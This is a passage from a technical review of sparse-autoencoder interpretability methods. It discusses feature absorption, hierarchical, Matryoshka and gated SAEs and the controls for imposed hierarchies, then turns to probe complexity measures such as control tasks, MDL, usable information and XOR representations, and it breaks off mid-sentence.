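Calling one latent the child of another means claiming that the child is active only when the parent is, that its meaning is narrower than the parent's, and that the relation reflects the structure of the studied network, not just the design of the autoencoder.

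The claim about activity is the easiest to test. For a parent p and a child c, researchers compute

coverage = (tokens on which p and c are both active) / (tokens on which c is active)

A coverage of 1 means the child is never active without the parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) define parent and child features by this condition in *A is for Absorption*, while other groups accept any pair of latents whose coverage is above a chosen threshold.

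The significance of high coverage depends on the architecture. In a gated SAE, a child can be active only if its parent is, so every assigned pair has perfect coverage even before training. If the architecture lets latents be active in any combination, high coverage is a real finding, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a hierarchy of meaning. For example, a corner unit might be active only when a certain edge unit is, even though a corner is not a kind of edge.

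In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found pairs of latents on GPT-2 Small with perfect coverage but unrelated meanings. One parent was active mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its children responded to narrower groups of such expressions, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on those words too, and coverage counts any activity above zero.

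Another parent was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the more selective latents that had one. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its high activity. But a parent active on a random 20% of tokens would have only about 0.2 coverage of an unrelated child. Both parents came from the gated SAE that Cao and colleagues propose, so the gate may have produced the perfect coverage.

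To test meaning as well, Cao and colleagues train a probe, here a linear classifier, to detect when the child is active. They take the probe's weight vector d* as the direction of the child's concept and score the pair as

min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the dictionary directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both directions contribute to the child's concept. The two children for time expressions score high with their parent and the political one scores low.

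### Why a flat dictionary distorts hierarchical features

Suppose that "dog" is present in 25% of inputs and "corgi" in 5%, always together with "dog". Chanin and colleagues generated data with these frequencies from four orthogonal, unit-length features and trained a shallow SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered the features perfectly when they were all independent. When one feature depended on another, as "corgi" does on "dog", the "dog" latent was active only on dogs that were not corgis, and the "corgi" latent added both the "dog" and "corgi" directions to the reconstruction.

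Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. With absorption, the SAE reconstructs every input exactly, while the average number of active latents for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If the dictionary vectors have length one, the L1 penalty also falls, from 0.30 to about 0.27. The SAE's loss is therefore lower when the "dog" latent fails to fire on some dogs.

The same thing happens in language models. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as large. It therefore adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would.

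Chanin and colleagues then switched off the "short" latent while the model was naming the word's first letter, and the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. Switching off the latent had no significant effect if they had first removed the "starts with S" direction from it. So the model does represent and use "starts with S" on this word, but the SAE's "starts with S" latent fails to detect it.

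Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption is the best reason to change the design, because a flat sparsity penalty works against general latents that have specific ones beneath them. However, a lower absorption rate shows only that general latents miss fewer of the inputs they should fire on. An SAE could reduce absorption without linking any general latent to the right specific ones.

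### Taking dictionary directions apart

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the dictionary directions of another SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and represented each direction with about four of them. It decomposed the direction of an "Albert Einstein" latent into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Each latent can have several parent meta-latents and share them with many other latents, so the structure is not a tree.

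The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the dictionary directions. By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training the directions would raise that figure somewhat, but probably not close to 55%, so the dictionary directions have components in common.

To test whether those components were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents that made up one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the wrong answers described random latents, so any hint of the topic was enough to find the right one. Each meta-latent's description also summarised all the latents that used it, about 85 on average, including the one GPT-4o-mini had to identify.

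A comparison with smaller SAEs is more convincing. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations, then retrained only the meta-SAE's encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. An SAE trained without the large dictionary therefore learns similar components, so they are not peculiar to the second round of training.

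It is less clear whether the relation between "Einstein" and "scientist" exists in GPT-2 or only in the large SAE. Leask and colleagues describe an SAE that can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, or with nine, one for each combination. Sparsity favours the nine, just as it favours the combination code for on-off features. A meta-SAE would then split "blue square" into "blue" and "square", undoing the first SAE's merger. It would split "short" into the word itself and "starts with S" for the same reason. In these cases, the parts may well be features of the network even though the composite exists only in the dictionary.

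Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The bottom level of a hierarchy would then depend on the size of the SAE the researcher trained.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, have the same encoder and decoder as a shallow SAE and differ only in the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points m₁ < m₂ < … in it. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all of them:

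L(x) = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + …

where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. Early latents have to do a reasonable job without the later ones, while later latents can specialise.

The dog and corgi example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "corgi". If "dog" is active on all dogs, this dictionary misses the corgi direction on 5% of inputs, and its average squared error is 0.05. If "corgi" has absorbed "dog", the dictionary misses both directions on those inputs, and the error doubles to 0.10. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by only 0.03λ, which is negligible at the λ of 0.00003 that Chanin and colleagues used.

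Mixing a fifth of the corgi direction into "dog" would lower the small dictionary's error slightly, to 0.04. The loss thus pulls the parent a little towards its common children.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with features arranged in a known tree, where each feature could be present only if its parent was. With as many latents as features, a standard SAE's latents for parent features turned off when their child features were present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active, and its dictionary directions matched the true ones with only small overlaps, perhaps because of the pull just described.

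The same kind of hole appeared in SAEs for a small transformer trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones and slightly worse reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs were also the best SAEs at recovering true features on SynthSAEBench, though that benchmark has feature trees built into it.

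A Matryoshka SAE does not assign late latents to early ones, so researchers have to look for pairs afterwards, usually by coverage. Since the training does not force any particular pair to be active together, a pair with high coverage and related meanings is better evidence of hierarchy than it would be in a gated SAE. The order of the latents is weak evidence, because the early latents are those that reduce the error most when few are available. On data with no hierarchy, these would be the most common or strongest features.

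The features may also change between training runs. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting keeps early latents general and useful but does not guarantee that the same latents appear across runs or sparsity levels.

### Gated levels

The two-level SAE of Muchane and colleagues builds the tree into its architecture. On each token, the top level keeps 32 latents. Beneath each one, a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents keeps only the strongest. The small SAE works in a space of four or eight dimensions, since variations on one concept should not need more. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the top level to reconstruct the activation on its own.

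Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a flat top-k SAE. This is unsurprising, because it can use up to 64 latents per reconstruction, compared with 32 for the flat SAE.

For interpretability, they relied on more specific tests than automated scores, citing the finding that random transformers can score well too. Absorption was lower than in the flat SAE and grew more slowly with width. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Converted into numbers of shared latents, their results are:

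| Language pair | Gated SAE | Flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 of 8 | 3.1 of 8 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The gated SAE shares between 0.7 and 0.9 more latents in every pair, a modest gain. Like the absorption test, this comparison tests how general the latents are, not whether the right sublatents sit under the right parents.

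As evidence of a hierarchy, Muchane and colleagues offer examples. A latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", and one for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce. The "Bay Area" latent has a sublatent for Stanford, which is in the Bay Area but is not a kind of Bay Area. The SAE picks a sublatent for every active parent, whether or not a more specific concept is present, and in a small-scale test on the model's output vocabulary the chosen sublatent was usually only weakly active. For clarity, the examples include only cases where it was strongly active.

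*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts this design to image classifiers. Its HiSAE also gates the second level but can keep several sublatents per parent. The construction could in principle extend to any depth, although Hill and colleagues stop at two discovered levels. The inputs are vectors from a model already trained to recognise broad labelled concepts, so the HiSAE only has to find the finer ones.

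Hill and colleagues tested both levels of the HiSAE on synthetic kitchen images. The first level should find ingredients, such as apples, and the second should find varieties, such as red apples. They trained the HiSAE without labels for either. They then matched the concepts it found with the withheld labels, trained a new classifier on those concepts, and compared the classifier's predictions with the true labels. The average area under the ROC curve over three random seeds was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. Guessing would give 0.5.

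This is a better test than a set of examples, because the labels existed before the tree. The procedure matched each ingredient partly by how well the sublatents fitted its varieties, so it tested the nesting as well as the individual concepts. But the averages leave out concepts with no match above 0.7. The labels also describe what is in the pictures, and a hierarchy among pictures of apples may not be one the classifier uses.

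The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues arranges latents in two or four levels, and each latent can have a parent in any lower-numbered level. The gate works as before, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the algorithm can move a child that stays inactive for more than 10 million tokens to a parent that has accumulated a large reconstruction error. The number of children under a parent therefore depends partly on where the SAE reconstructs badly, not only on how many kinds of thing the parent covers.

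Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small and compared them with Matryoshka, top-k and matching-pursuit SAEs. For 100 parents per SAE, they counted how many proposed children passed a version of the test with d*. A parent-child pair passed if both its directions were among the five dictionary directions closest to the probe's. Tree SAEs had a substantially larger share of passing pairs than the others, even when Cao and colleagues chose the pairs by coverage instead of taking them from the tree.

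However, the comparison favours Tree SAEs because their training encourages half of what the test measures. Cao and colleagues prove that the gate and the loss together push a parent's direction towards its children's concepts. They also report that Tree SAEs have many dead latents and still contain pairs that fail the test.

### Picking one direction at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds a preference for hierarchy into the encoder without specifying a tree. It starts from evidence that, in language models, the directions for a general concept and its refinements are at right angles, while those for refinements of the same concept may overlap. Its matching-pursuit SAE picks one direction at a time and subtracts it from the activation, so the remainder is at right angles to the direction just removed.

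This suits such data well. If an activation is the sum of a "dog" direction and a corgi correction at right angles to it, subtracting "dog" leaves the correction unchanged. The overlap between the corgi and greyhound corrections then does little harm, because the encoder selects the better match and removes it.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on synthetic trees, varying the similarity between directions on the same level, and reported the median of ten runs. Only the matching-pursuit SAE reproduced both the overlaps within levels and the right angles between levels. Matryoshka SAEs had recovered the tree in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment but did not reproduce both properties here, possibly because Costa and colleagues made siblings overlap. Costa and colleagues designed their encoder for exactly this geometry, so the result is weak evidence about networks with a different geometry.

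The advantage did not carry over to GPT-2. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best, but they had more absorption and splitting than ordinary top-k SAEs, and their latents were harder to interpret. Matching-pursuit SAEs had also done poorly on SynthSAEBench.

The greedy choice may be responsible. Suppose that a corgi's activation is the "dog" direction plus 0.6 times the correction. The reading along "dog" is 1. If the dictionary also contains a merged direction that points straight at the activation, the reading along it is about 1.17. The encoder picks the merged direction, which leaves no residual, so "dog" never becomes active. Once training has produced a merged direction, this encoder always picks it over "dog".

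### A control from image models

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* concerns a different kind of structure, but its controls would suit hierarchical SAEs too. Image models divide a picture into patches and compute an activation for each. An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches wouldn't change it. The paper calls this an independence prior, a built-in assumption that the concepts in neighbouring patches are independent. It argues that this assumption causes fragmentation, in which a latent for grass, for example, fails to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn.

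Before changing the SAE, the researchers checked whether the activations violated the assumption. They measured how much of a patch's activation they could predict from its neighbours and from the same number of random patches in the same image. The neighbours predicted more, so the activations already had spatial structure before any SAE was applied.

The Spatial-SAE uses two sparse codes. It estimates the first from a patch's neighbours, without using the patch itself, and the second from whatever the first fails to reconstruct. Extra loss terms encourage neighbouring patches to have similar first codes and different second codes. This is a form of stacking on residual errors, with shared content at the first level and local detail at the second.

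In all 300 paired runs on synthetic images with known concepts, the top-k version had a higher MCC than the standard SAE but worse reconstruction. On DINOv2, a vision model, top-k latents raised the average F1 score of each class's best latent from 57.5% to 65.4% of the score of a linear classifier for the same class.

Two codes in succession might help for reasons unrelated to space, so the researchers also trained the same two-code model on the synthetic data without the spatial terms. Adding the terms raised the F1 score throughout, by up to 6.9 percentage points. Because both versions had two codes, this comparison separates the effect of the spatial assumption from that of the second code. The improvement does not show that DINOv2 learned the spatial structure, since an untrained network would presumably also give similar activations to neighbouring patches with similar pixels.

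### Can stacking impose a tree on any data?

Hierarchical clustering algorithms return a tree even for points scattered at random, and a gated SAE must likewise put its sublatents under some parent. How far the published results answer this worry depends on what each group compared its hierarchy with:

| Design | Is the tree built in? | Main comparison for the hierarchy | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
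| Meta-SAE (Leask and colleagues) | No | Random latents as wrong answers; directions from smaller SAEs | None in the main text |
| Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann and colleagues) | Only the order of the latents | Flat SAE on data from a known tree | Recurrence not guaranteed |
| Two-level gated SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Yes | Flat SAE on the same activations | None in the main text |
| HiSAE (Hill and colleagues) | Yes | Withheld human labels | Three seeds |
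| Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, but parents can change in training | Other SAEs on the same activations | Several sizes and sparsity levels; no seeds in the main text |
| Matching-pursuit SAE (Costa and colleagues) | No | Other SAEs on data from a known tree | Ten runs on synthetic data |

None of these comparisons uses an untrained network or data known to have no hierarchy. Such controls matter because an SAE can make one property the child of another even when the two are independent. Suppose a network represents "French" and "contract" as directions at right angles, and each property occurs independently in half of all texts. A gated SAE that can use only one top-level feature and one of its children per text cannot represent both properties of a French contract at the top level. It can still reconstruct the activation perfectly if "contract" is the top-level feature and has a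 child that adds the French direction.

This child is active only when "contract" is, and French contracts are a narrower category than contracts. A probe for the child's activity would point midway between the "contract" and "French" directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so the pair would also do well on Cao and colleagues' test. Yet the network has no such tree, and the SAE could equally have put "contract" under "French". Real gated SAEs have more slots, but the same pressure exists whenever an activation contains more features than the top level can hold.

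Sensible descriptions do not establish that the network has a hierarchy either. A child feature that is active on only some of its parent's tokens will usually get a narrower description than the parent, whatever the network does. The uniqueness results for multi-layer codes do not establish it, because they assume the layered structure in question.

The best reply is that hierarchy has independent support. Muchane and colleagues based their design on work by Park and colleagues, who found that, for known categories, a language model's vector for a specific concept is roughly the vector for the general one plus a correction at right angles to it. The flat SAE also imposes a structure, as the "short" example shows. If language models do store "corgi" as "dog" plus a correction, a gated SAE imposes less on them than a flat one. This is a good reason to try gated designs, but evidence about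 categories chosen in advance does not establish that each of the thousands of parent–child pairs an SAE learns is real.

Researchers could check those pairs by training a probe to detect the child's property on all tokens, including those where the parent is inactive. The probe would find "French" in many texts that are not contracts, but it should not find "corgi" without "dog". An imposed tree would probably also contain nearly the same French direction under several parents, such as "contract", "letter" and "novel", and these near-duplicates are easy to look for in a finished dictionary.

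Training with several random seeds would provide a different check, because an imposed hierarchy may change between runs. "French" and "contract" are independent features, so either could become the parent of the other, but "corgi" can never be the parent of "dog", because most dogs are not corgis. A tree that changes between runs is therefore suspect, though a stable tree could still be imposed, since the more common or stronger of two independent features might become the parent every time.

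The most direct control would be to test the method on synthetic data with no hierarchy, which researchers could generate by making the features in a benchmark such as SynthSAEBench independent. The share of pairs that the method still classified as parent and child would be its false-positive rate. A transformer with random weights would test something different, because its activations can reflect a hierarchy in the text, where every mention of a corgi is also a mention of a dog. If an SAE found the same hierarchy in the random and trained models, that hierarchy would not be evidence of anything the trained model had learned.

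## Probe complexity and who computed the feature

Before anyone trained a deep SAE, researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the network has probably made the property easy to read, but a powerful probe may itself have computed the property from other information in the activations. The latents of a deep SAE raise the same doubt. Because SAEs train without labels, only some of the solutions for probes apply to them.

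### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They pointed out that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To measure how much a probe can learn on its own, they invented control tasks. Their part-of-speech data had 45 tags. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo has no reason to represent these assignments, and a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Then

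selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore suspected that its small advantage on the real task came from the probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

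They still saw a use for non-linear probes, because they concluded that simple probes cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8% even after they had tuned it for selectivity, while the best simple probe reached 91.0%.

The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suggested that it had detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the activation contained both features but the probe computed their combination, much as a deep encoder might create a spurious latent.

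Control tasks are poor at detecting this kind of combination, because they measure how well a probe memorises words. Two hidden units are enough to combine two features, so the fairly selective ten-unit probe could still do it easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same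 position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the second control, with an area under the ROC curve that was higher by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other.

Accuracy on a control task also depends on what the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels from the language model through a prompt. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look unselective, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing helpful for a random task. They do contain the word's identity, which is what the control task requires.

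### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

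H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before the representation R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't calculate H(T | R) directly, so they replace it with H_q, the average prediction loss of a probe q. An imperfect probe always has a higher loss than the ideal one, so on average it underestimates the information R contains about T. The best-performing probe therefore gives the tightest estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe learning the task is the same thing as the representation encoding it.

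They also objected to selectivity as a goal because it favours probes that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memory.

They point out an awkward consequence of their argument. If every sentence produces a different activation, the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. We would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Likewise, if the text contains full information about whether it is "French or a contract, but not both", so do the activations, whether or not the network ever computes that property.

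Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that simple probes may reveal how easy the information is to extract, and urged others to define this ease properly. In theory, BERT's activation for a word in context contains at least as much information about its part of speech as a fastText vector, which ignores context. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimate of this information was lower for BERT than for fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They had trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. So even strong probes with limited data partly measure how easily they can extract the information.

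### Putting a price on complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Suppose that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe makes the labels cheap to send, but Bob needs the probe too, and a complicated one is expensive. One version of the total cost is the variational code:

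L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the weights. The second is the code length for the n labels y given the activations x, averaged over weights drawn from β.

The online code avoids sending any weights:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels.
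2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block at a cost of −log₂ p(y | x) bits per label.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the later blocks are cheap. With a two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo, Voita and Titov found:

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random tags |
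|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 kilobits |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Training with the variational code also removed unnecessary units from the probe. On the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones. The online code gave similar results, and the comparison between real and random tags held across ten probe designs.

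A long list of arbitrary labels takes many bits to describe. A simple combination of two features needs only two hidden units and few examples, so its code could be only slightly longer than that of a single feature. Description length is therefore much better at detecting memorisation than at detecting a small computation by the probe.

Any single score also fixes an exchange rate between accuracy and simplicity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, avoided this by training many probes, plotting accuracy against complexity, and keeping those that no other probe beat on both. These form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, up to a fixed limit on complexity, summarises the trade-off. For a linear probe with weight matrix W, they measured complexity by the nuclear norm ‖W‖\*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They varied λ in the training loss

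−(sum of log-probabilities of the correct labels) + λ‖W‖\*

For other probes, they used the training accuracy that a probe of the same design reached on shuffled labels.

Considering only the simplest probes gave absurd results. For parts of speech, these probes did better on one-hot vectors, which give each word its own dimension and contain no linguistic knowledge, than on BERT. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and looking up each word in a table was already 86% accurate in English. On the harder task of parsing whole sentences, BERT had an area of 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. The results still depend on how complexity is measured, and *Pareto Probing* calls the choice of measure a very open problem.

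Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, took a different approach and fixed in advance what the reader of the representation can compute. Let V be the set of predictors the reader may use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in that loss:

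H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | X)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that a predictor in V can achieve on Y without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a more limited V, processing X can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but makes the information usable for someone who cannot break the code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, noting that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

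A deep SAE encoder can create usable information in the same way, by computing something that a linear reader could not extract from the activation. The relevant reader would be the rest of the language model, but nobody knows how to define a set V that captures what its later layers can extract.

### A property that only the probe computes

Suppose that an activation contains "French" and "contract" as two directions g₁ and g₂, at right angles and of length one:

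x = a·g₁ + b·g₂

where a and b are 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. All four combinations are equally common. A linear probe reports "exactly one" when w·x is greater than a threshold t. To be right in every case, it would need

- w·g₁ > t and w·g₂ > t, for texts with one property
- 0 ≤ t, for texts with neither
- w·g₁ + w·g₂ ≤ t, for texts with both

Adding the first two conditions gives w·g₁ + w·g₂ > 2t, which is at least t, so the last condition fails. The probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%, for example by reporting "at least one". With one hidden layer, a probe can compute

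ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

where a = g₁·x and b = g₂·x. This is 1 if exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise, so the accuracy is 100%. The different measures give:

| Measure | "French" | "French or a contract, but not both" |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable information, linear probe | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Usable information, one hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy, linear probe | 100% | 75% |
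| Best accuracy, one hidden layer | 100% | 100% |

The zero applies to a logistic probe, which outputs a probability. Its loss is lowest when it outputs 50% every time, because any other setting adds more loss on the cases it gets wrong than it removes on the rest. Adding a hidden layer recovers the full bit, but this only shows that the activation contains both pieces of information needed to compute it.

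### Combinations that language models already contain

The example assumes that the activation contains only the two separate directions. A language model might also have a direction for "exactly one of the two features is present", the exclusive or (XOR). In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) tried to refute the claim that models contain XORs of arbitrary features even when the XORs have no obvious use, but his results convinced him that the claim was right.

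Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. He trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, taken at the final full stop. The probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether exactly one of these was the case (their XOR). In every case he checked, including pairs such as "true" and "banana", a linear probe detected the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. When he shuffled the model's weights, the probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but reached at most 75% accuracy on their XOR.

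Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could read it. He noted that he would normally also require the model to use the probe's direction. His finding therefore doesn't show that the model uses the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

One commenter suggested that XORs arise from interference. If the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, the activation contains a small extra term,

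x = a·g₁ + b·g₂ + ε·ab·h

where h is a direction at right angles to the other two and ε is a small number. A linear probe can then compute

g₁·x + g₂·x − (2/ε)(h·x) = a + b − 2ab

which is exactly the XOR. If ε is 0.1, the probe has to weight h twenty times as heavily as g₁, so this works only if there is little noise along h. The explanation fits Marks's observation that the XOR was much less prominent than the two features. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, while their XOR only began to appear from the sixth.

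The finding may not be general. A commenter tried to replicate it on another model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. The probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR, though the commenter had low confidence in this early result. Another commenter reported that on the small model Pythia-70M, accuracy exceeded 75% only at the last layer and one stage of training. Experiments with random ReLU layers suggested that XORs can emerge without training if the features are duplicated.

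The number of XORs a model can contain is also limited. One commenter proved that if every XOR of any subset of n features is linearly readable, the activation needs on the order of 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for every XOR of at most 24 features. A model with thousands of features can therefore contain many XORs of pairs, but not every XOR of larger groups.

If a deep SAE has a latent for an XOR, the network may have already computed that XOR, in which case a shallow encoder could detect it too. But being able to read a property with a linear probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the property may be a by-product that the network never uses.

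### From probes to SAE encoders

Each latent in a shallow SAE has the form of a linear probe with a threshold. O'Neill and colleagues trained an MLP encoder on GPT-2 Small in which each latent is a probe with 8,448 hidden units, although all the latents share those units. Hewitt and Liang thought 1,000 hidden units were far too many for a probe.

The comparison is limited because a probe learns from labels and an SAE does not, so an SAE has no labels to randomize. Researchers could train the same encoder on random labels, but this would only measure what it can learn under supervision. *Pareto Probing* distinguishes a model's capacity, the functions it can represent, from its bias, the functions that training is likely to reach. A deep encoder can compute an enormous number of combinations, but it learns only those that help with reconstruction or sparsity. An SAE trained on a random network,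 the baseline discussed earlier, is closer to a control task because it uses the real training loss.

This loss can rule out latents that a supervised probe would readily learn. Suppose an SAE with a linear decoder and no offset has latents for "French", "contract" and "exactly one", which write the directions d_F, d_C and d_X. To reconstruct all four kinds of text perfectly, it needs

d_F + d_X = g₁, d_C + d_X = g₂ and d_F + d_C = g₁ + g₂

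Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2d_X = 0. The "exactly one" latent therefore contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a sparsity penalty would remove it. Real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly and have many other latents, so this removal isn't guaranteed in practice. The argument doesn't hold for a non-linear decoder, as in the earlier example where such a latent lowered L0.

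Superposition is a legitimate reason for an encoder to be non-linear. One example uses the three directions g₁, g₂ and g₃ from earlier, which are 120 degrees apart in a plane and add up to zero. The second feature is either absent or present at strength 0.4. Either way, the first feature, the third or neither is present at strength 1. This gives six cases, three with the second feature and three without.

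No linear probe can get all six right. To leave the zero activation out, its threshold t must be at least zero. To detect the second feature alone, w·g₂ must then be positive. The probe must also detect it alongside the first feature and alongside the third:

w·(g₁ + 0.4g₂) > t and w·(g₃ + 0.4g₂) > t

Since g₁ + g₃ = −g₂, adding these gives −0.2(w·g₂) > 2t. But then w·g₂ would have to be negative. If the six cases are equally common, the best linear probe is 83% accurate, while the two-step encoder described earlier recovers the feature perfectly.

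Linear probes therefore fail on both "exactly one" and this weak feature, even though the network writes a separate direction only for the weak feature. A researcher who prefers simple probes would reject both, while one who prefers the best-performing probe would accept both.

### Predicting a deep latent from one direction

Researchers could still use linear probes to sort deep latents, by treating each latent's activity as the label. Cao and colleagues trained probes of this kind to check parent and child latents, but the studies of deep encoders described above did not use them to test the extra layers. The test would have the following steps:

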